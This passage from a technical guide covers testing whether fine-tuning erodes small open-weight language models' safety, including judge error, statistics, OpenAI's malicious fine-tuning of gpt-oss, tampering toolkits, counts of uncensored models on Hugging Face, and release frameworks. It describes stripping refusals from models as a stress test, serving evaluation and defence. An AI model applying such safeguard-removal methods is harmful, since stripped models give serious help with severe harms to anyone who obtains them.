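| Keyword matching | Stock refusal phrases | Misses unusual refusals, and counts nonsense as compliance |
| Trained classifier | The kinds of harm or refusal in its training data | Unreliable on replies unlike that data |
| Language model with a rubric | Whatever the rubric asks for, including quality | Costs more, and results depend on the model and the rubric |

Classifiers also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with a classifier from the safety test SORRY-Bench, which detects compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something safe. For Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness sometimes fell while compliance rose as training continued.

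Even with the same judge, the choice of requests can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. Llama Guard rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's requests but less safe on requests drawn from BeaverTails. So a tester should use at least two sets of requests, and keep the sets and the judge the same before and after training.

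Some judging error can be corrected by hand-labelling a sample of replies. If the judge flags a share d of the truly harmful replies and a share f of the harmless ones, then:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (d) and 4% of harmless ones (f), and it flags 8.3% of all replies. The true rate of harmful replies is then (8.3 − 4)/(90 − 4), or 5%. If fine-tuning makes the replies less coherent and f rises to 10%, the judge will flag 14.0% of replies, and the model will seem much more harmful even though the true rate is still 5%. The sample used to estimate d and f therefore has to include replies from both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

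### How much of a change is chance

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 200 requests before fine-tuning and 20 of 200 afterwards. The rate has doubled, from 5% to 10%. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) = 0.026

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5 points. The rise is 5 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no change to a rise of 10 points. With 800 requests and the same rates, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 2.6 points, because quadrupling the number of requests halves the standard error.

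A paired analysis can get more from the same 200 requests. It looks at which individual answers changed. Let b be the number of requests that went from safe to harmful and c the number that went the other way. With n requests, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the model still fails on the ten original requests and also fails on ten others, b is 10 and c is 0. The interval is then plus or minus 3 points, which excludes zero. If fine-tuning had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and all ten would be in the same direction only about once in 500 tests. But if 18 answers became harmful and 8 became safe, the interval would be plus or minus 4.9 points, hardly narrower than before. Pairing helps most when the model tends to fail on the same requests each time.

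None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. Every combination became substantially more harmful than its starting model, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The spread was widest for Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs, which complied with between 73% and 82% of requests.

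Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied when they tested the same model repeatedly. Most products pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another. Fine-tuned models varied more between runs than the original models did. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The researchers recommend testing every setting that users can change, including extreme values.

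Three seeds are often too few. Paramkusham's corrected rates for Llama after legal training were 10.5%, 12.0% and 8.0%. Their mean is 10.2%, but with three seeds the 95% interval is plus or minus 5 points, which includes the original 8.5%. Five seeds with the same spread would halve the interval.

Extra requests can't replace extra seeds. The variance of an average score is roughly:

p(1 − p)/n + σ²/S

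If the harmful rate is 10% and its standard deviation between training runs with different seeds is 4 points, one run tested on 200 requests has a standard error of 4.5 points. Testing that run on 800 requests lowers the error only to 4.1 points, while averaging four runs on the same 200 requests lowers it to 2.9.

Training with several random seeds matters most to someone comparing training methods. For someone adapting a single model to ship, testing that model repeatedly is a better use of money than training four others. Cost is a constraint on hosted models, where a single training run on Dolly cost Fraser and colleagues $37.95. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and they had to drop ten of the questions.

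### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 assessment of gpt-oss is a detailed public example of testing an open-weight model by tampering with it before release. The design can be scaled down for small models. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then attacked the 120-billion-parameter version as that attacker would.

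The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it had access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity. They compared it with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", its threshold for severe risk.

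The biology results show why testing only the released version is not enough. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the malicious training it scored above the expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

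Cybersecurity training achieved little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched the released model on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

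The best-documented criticism is from METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method before release. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't check whether the verdict follows from the published scores.

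METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more data, better tools or further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not train the rival open-weight models maliciously, so the comparison understates what those models could do. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

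The smaller, 20-billion-parameter version probably has less dangerous knowledge to draw on, but it was not put through the malicious training, so its resistance to tampering remains untested.

The developer of a 3-billion-parameter model can follow the same plan on a small budget. The developer writes down what resources the attacker has, removes the refusals from a copy of the model, gives the copy the tools an attacker would have, and compares its scores with those of experts and similar public models. If the copy does poorly, the developer should check that weak testing isn't the reason.

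### Available toolkits

Three open-source toolkits can save a tester from building all this. *SafeTuneBed* suits adapters and hosts because it covers defences used before, during and after fine-tuning, and can mix a chosen share of harmful data into ordinary tasks. Its developers built it after finding that more than 60% of 24 recent defences had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. It scores replies by keywords and with a language-model judge. The keyword scorer's handling of curly apostrophes is worth checking.

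*TamperBench*, its successor, suits developers who publish weights, because a single script can run the tampering tests described earlier on a new model.

The third is the *Safety Gap Toolkit* by Dombrowski and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions, it compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. It can simulate deliberate and accidental loss of safeguards, but it can't yet fine-tune quantised models.

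### Passing, repairing or withholding a model

Whoever runs the tests should set the limits before seeing any results. A tutoring app for children needs stricter limits than a tool that sorts invoices. Suppose harmful compliance may rise by at most 3 points. The model passes only if the whole 95% interval for that rise is below 3 points and both utility and over-refusal are within their own limits. The results must come from the exact file that will ship, after any quantisation or merging.

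By this rule, the earlier rise of 5 points, plus or minus 5, is neither a pass nor a clear failure, and the adapter needs testing on more requests. If 800 requests gave the same rise, with 40 answers becoming harmful and none becoming safe, the paired interval would run from 3.5 to 6.5 points. The model would then need repair, preferably by retraining the original model more gently.

Testing more versions of a model makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If each of five unsafe versions has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Whoever adapts the model should therefore keep a separate set of requests for the final check and use it only once.

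Anyone who adapts or hosts a model should withhold it if it still fails after repair. A developer planning to publish weights should also withhold them if a tampered copy gives serious help with severe harms, even if the untampered version refuses harmful requests well. If the tampering tests are inconclusive, the developer should wait, because publication can't be undone.

A pass applies only to the requests, languages, settings and attacks tested. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 requests, its true rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.5%. Tampering tests are even more limited. An attack that succeeds in 100 steps proves that the safeguard can fail that quickly, but a safeguard that withstands one attack for 10,000 steps may fail sooner under another.

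## What developers do and what official guidance asks

Developers' reports and public model repositories show which safeguards are in use and how often people remove them. This evidence is observational, so it can't show whether a safeguard works. A report may also leave out work the developer did.

### What developers disclose

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues took the organisations that had released a foundation model that year and picked the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They checked the documentation for each organisation's most popular model for five kinds of safeguard: curating training data for safety, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged release, and ways to trace modified copies.

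Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in the gpt-oss assessment described earlier. The table shows six of the ten families.

| Model family | Data curation for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
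| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A section | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |

The table measures how much developers wrote, not the quality of their work. Some of the paragraphs describe adding safety examples late in training rather than filtering pretraining text. Casper and colleagues also caution that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Either way, someone choosing a model to adapt can't learn from the documentation how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

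A later and wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It examined 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none.

Companies seem to do more to prevent harmful fine-tuning when they control the training run. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Google's downloadable Gemma models or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It does list safety mitigations for Google's service for fine-tuning its closed Gemini models.

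### Gemma 4

The smallest Gemma 4 models are among the most capable of their size, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers their safety in about two pages. Google filtered the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and removed toxic outputs from the post-training data. It then trained the models to follow policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

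Google tested every model size without external filters, which is the right choice for an open-weight model. It reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3 but gives no rates, so the results can't serve as a baseline for other tests. Google also doesn't say how much text its data filters removed or describe any test after fine-tuning, although it released the models under a licence that lets people customise them.

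### The Beam pipeline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is much more detailed. Beam is an open-weight model that uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Its results don't apply directly to small models, but a smaller team could copy many of the steps.

Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining data. It also says it excluded material such as malware source code, but it leaves filtering for specific harms to future models.

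Much of Beam's protection against biological misuse therefore depends on refusals. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and above the 31% reference score for human experts. On a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate, and answered 97.2% of harmless ones. This is a good balance for the model as released, but retraining could easily upset it.

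Reflection trained refusals into a separate copy of the model, called the safety teacher. The first step was supervised fine-tuning on examples made as follows:

1. A model received the company's safety policy and a request, and wrote several answers with its reasoning.
2. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy.
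4. The safety teacher trained on the results without seeing the policy, so it had to learn the principles.

Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's fine-tuning data. After each round, Reflection looked for prompts that still caused harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the next round. Some examples begin with a conversation that has already turned harmful and teach the model to recover, much like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used against shallow refusals.

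The second step was reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. It rewarded the safety teacher for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. Reflection then distilled this teacher and a second one, trained for general ability, into the final model.

The last two steps had opposite effects. Reinforcement learning raised correct refusals by 8.3% relative to the previous stage and lowered helpful answers to harmless requests by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised helpful answers by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two steps together raised correct refusals by about 3.5% (1.083 × 0.956) and lowered helpful answers by about 1.6% (0.895 × 1.099). A developer who tested only the safety teacher would have misjudged the released model, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests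 and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

When Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method, over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while success on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. If the trend also holds at smaller sizes, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way might refuse many more harmless requests, so small teams using this method should monitor over-refusal closely.

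To decide whether to release Beam, Reflection asked whether it would add risk beyond that of comparable open models, and concluded that it would not materially add any. Part of the evidence was a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a pandemic virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3, another open model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person in the Kimi group earned about 85% of its points. Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant.

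### Modified models in circulation

People share models with their safeguards removed on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories linked to removing safeguards. These were 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges with other models and 178 harmful datasets. A language model sorted the repositories, so the counts are approximate.

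Small models are the most popular targets. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of all entries, and 10a Labs notes that they are the easiest to run on laptops and consumer graphics cards.

Compressed copies make removal difficult because they are often in other people's accounts and stay available after the original is deleted. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies also circulate on other sites.

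The number of original modified models published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards, once an automated tool had made modifying them much easier. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

In an earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The average is a poor guide to a typical model's downloads because one model had more than 2.5 million. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models under its content policy.

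These counts show that removing refusals is routine, but they don't measure the resulting harm. Researchers, hobbyists and automated systems all download these models, and some people want an uncensored model for fiction or security work.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues propose a release procedure for this situation. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has an interest in rules that allow open release, though it has changed its own practice. Casper and colleagues found none of their five safeguards in the documentation for GLM-4.5. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

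Under the framework, developers should judge the most capable version that someone could make from the weights. Before release, they should simulate harmful fine-tuning and the other kinds of tampering described earlier. Auditors should get full access to the weights and internal activations. Developers should then compare the result with tools that people can already use.

Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the harm. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. These groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

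The result places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even from maliciously modified versions | Release the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for severe harm | Suspend release |

Developers who change a model's training data, post-training method, architecture, tools or form of release should retest whatever the change affects. This would apply to a developer who adds web search to a small model trained on filtered text, since search can supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

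The framework formally covers only models near the frontier of capability. For releases well below it, Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance by companies and open-source communities. Most small models would qualify today. However, the green zone also requires acceptable risk from maliciously modified versions, so a small model's refusals aren't enough to place it there, and someone still has to estimate what a copy could do with those refusals removed.

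The framework's main weakness is that it gives no formula for combining the four factors. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement and accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. Two developers could therefore both follow the framework and put similar models in different zones.

### NIST, the EU and the UK

Official guidance makes few specific demands of small models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, including a 2024 draft on misuse risk from "dual-use foundation models". That term comes from a 2023 executive order, which defined such models as having at least tens of billions of parameters and so excluded small ones. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework has no such size limit, and *Beyond the Binary*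 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that it could apply to open-weight models but isn't enforceable.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most advanced models must carry out evaluations (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For open models with "systemic risk", Tse and colleagues list evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the requirements. Because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users (Özcan and colleagues).

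Small models will rarely reach the systemic-risk category through their training computation. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need:

10²⁵ / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 208 trillion tokens

That is almost nine times the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain Beam. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, so a model below the threshold isn't completely exempt.

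Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original model. The longest retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, so a run can seriously damage a model's safeguards while staying far below that threshold. Someone making an ordinary modification would gain no new duties as a model provider, although other parts of the Act may cover the finished product.

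The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has contributed research and advice, including a 2025 overview of safeguards for open-weight models that covers all five kinds Casper and colleagues looked for. According to Tse and colleagues, the institute also supports releasing external filters with the weights, to help prevent accidental misuse and give people who adapt the models something to build on.

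The institute's site also hosts research by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arguing that testing with prompts alone is inadequate for open-weight models. Prompts establish only a lower bound on a model's worst possible behaviour, so the researchers propose also changing its weights or activations during testing. The argument applies equally to small models.

| Guidance | Legal force | Small models | People who modify models |
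|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Voluntary | Below the size range of the 2024 misuse draft | Can use the general framework |
| EU | Binding Act, voluntary code | Rarely subject to evaluation duties | Become providers only after a significant change |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and advice | Methods apply at any size | Can use released filters as a starting point |
| Tse and colleagues | Voluntary | Lighter measures if well below the frontier | Should set up their own risk processes |

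### How much precaution a small model needs

The case for light precautions rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that openness should be judged this way. By that standard, another model with 3 billion parameters adds very little risk if it contains less knowledge than the thousands of models already available to download with their safeguards removed.

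Heavy precautions also have drawbacks. TAR, the only released defence that clearly reduced worst-case harm in *TamperBench*, also removed much of the model's general ability. Every honest user would have a less capable model, while an attacker could choose a different one. Özcan and colleagues add that some of the ten most-downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, and argue against treating them all alike.

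People who want stronger precautions point out that small models are becoming more capable. Google compared the smallest Gemma 4 model, which has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Test | Gemma 4, 2.3 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 42.4 |
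| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 44.0 | 29.1 |

Google DeepMind describes this as similar performance with a tenth of the parameters. The true ratio is nearer a fifth, because the new, smaller model has 5 billion parameters in total, including large lookup tables for its vocabulary. Some of the gain probably comes from letting it reason at length before it answers. It leads in mathematics and programming but trails on the broadest test of knowledge. The comparison is therefore better evidence that small models are catching up in reasoning than that they now have the specialist knowledge needed for the most dangerous tasks.

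Wide distribution strengthens the case for caution. The weights of a compressed copy of that Gemma model need only 0.8 gigabytes, which is small enough for a phone. Some serious harms also don't require a model near the frontier. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Releases are permanent, so the weights remain available as attackers find better tools and data. But marginal risk is usually judged once, against the models that exist at the time. Tse and colleagues, like Wallace and colleagues, are concerned that this can miss a gradual build-up of risk across releases.

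The thousands of stripped models support both sides. They make the next small release less significant, but they also show that its refusals probably won't last. They don't establish that a particular new model is weak enough to need only light measures, so a developer has to test a stripped copy of it to find out.

Small models are cheap to retrain, so a tampering test is much less of a burden than a defence that weakens the model for everyone. Proportionality is therefore a poor argument against testing small models, though it is a good one against burdensome training defences. Mougán and colleagues ask evaluation designers to record how informative and burdensome each evaluation is, so that regulators can choose the least demanding test that still provides the information they need. Developers of small models could start by recording the hours and money spent on each tampering test and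 whether its result changed the decision to release.
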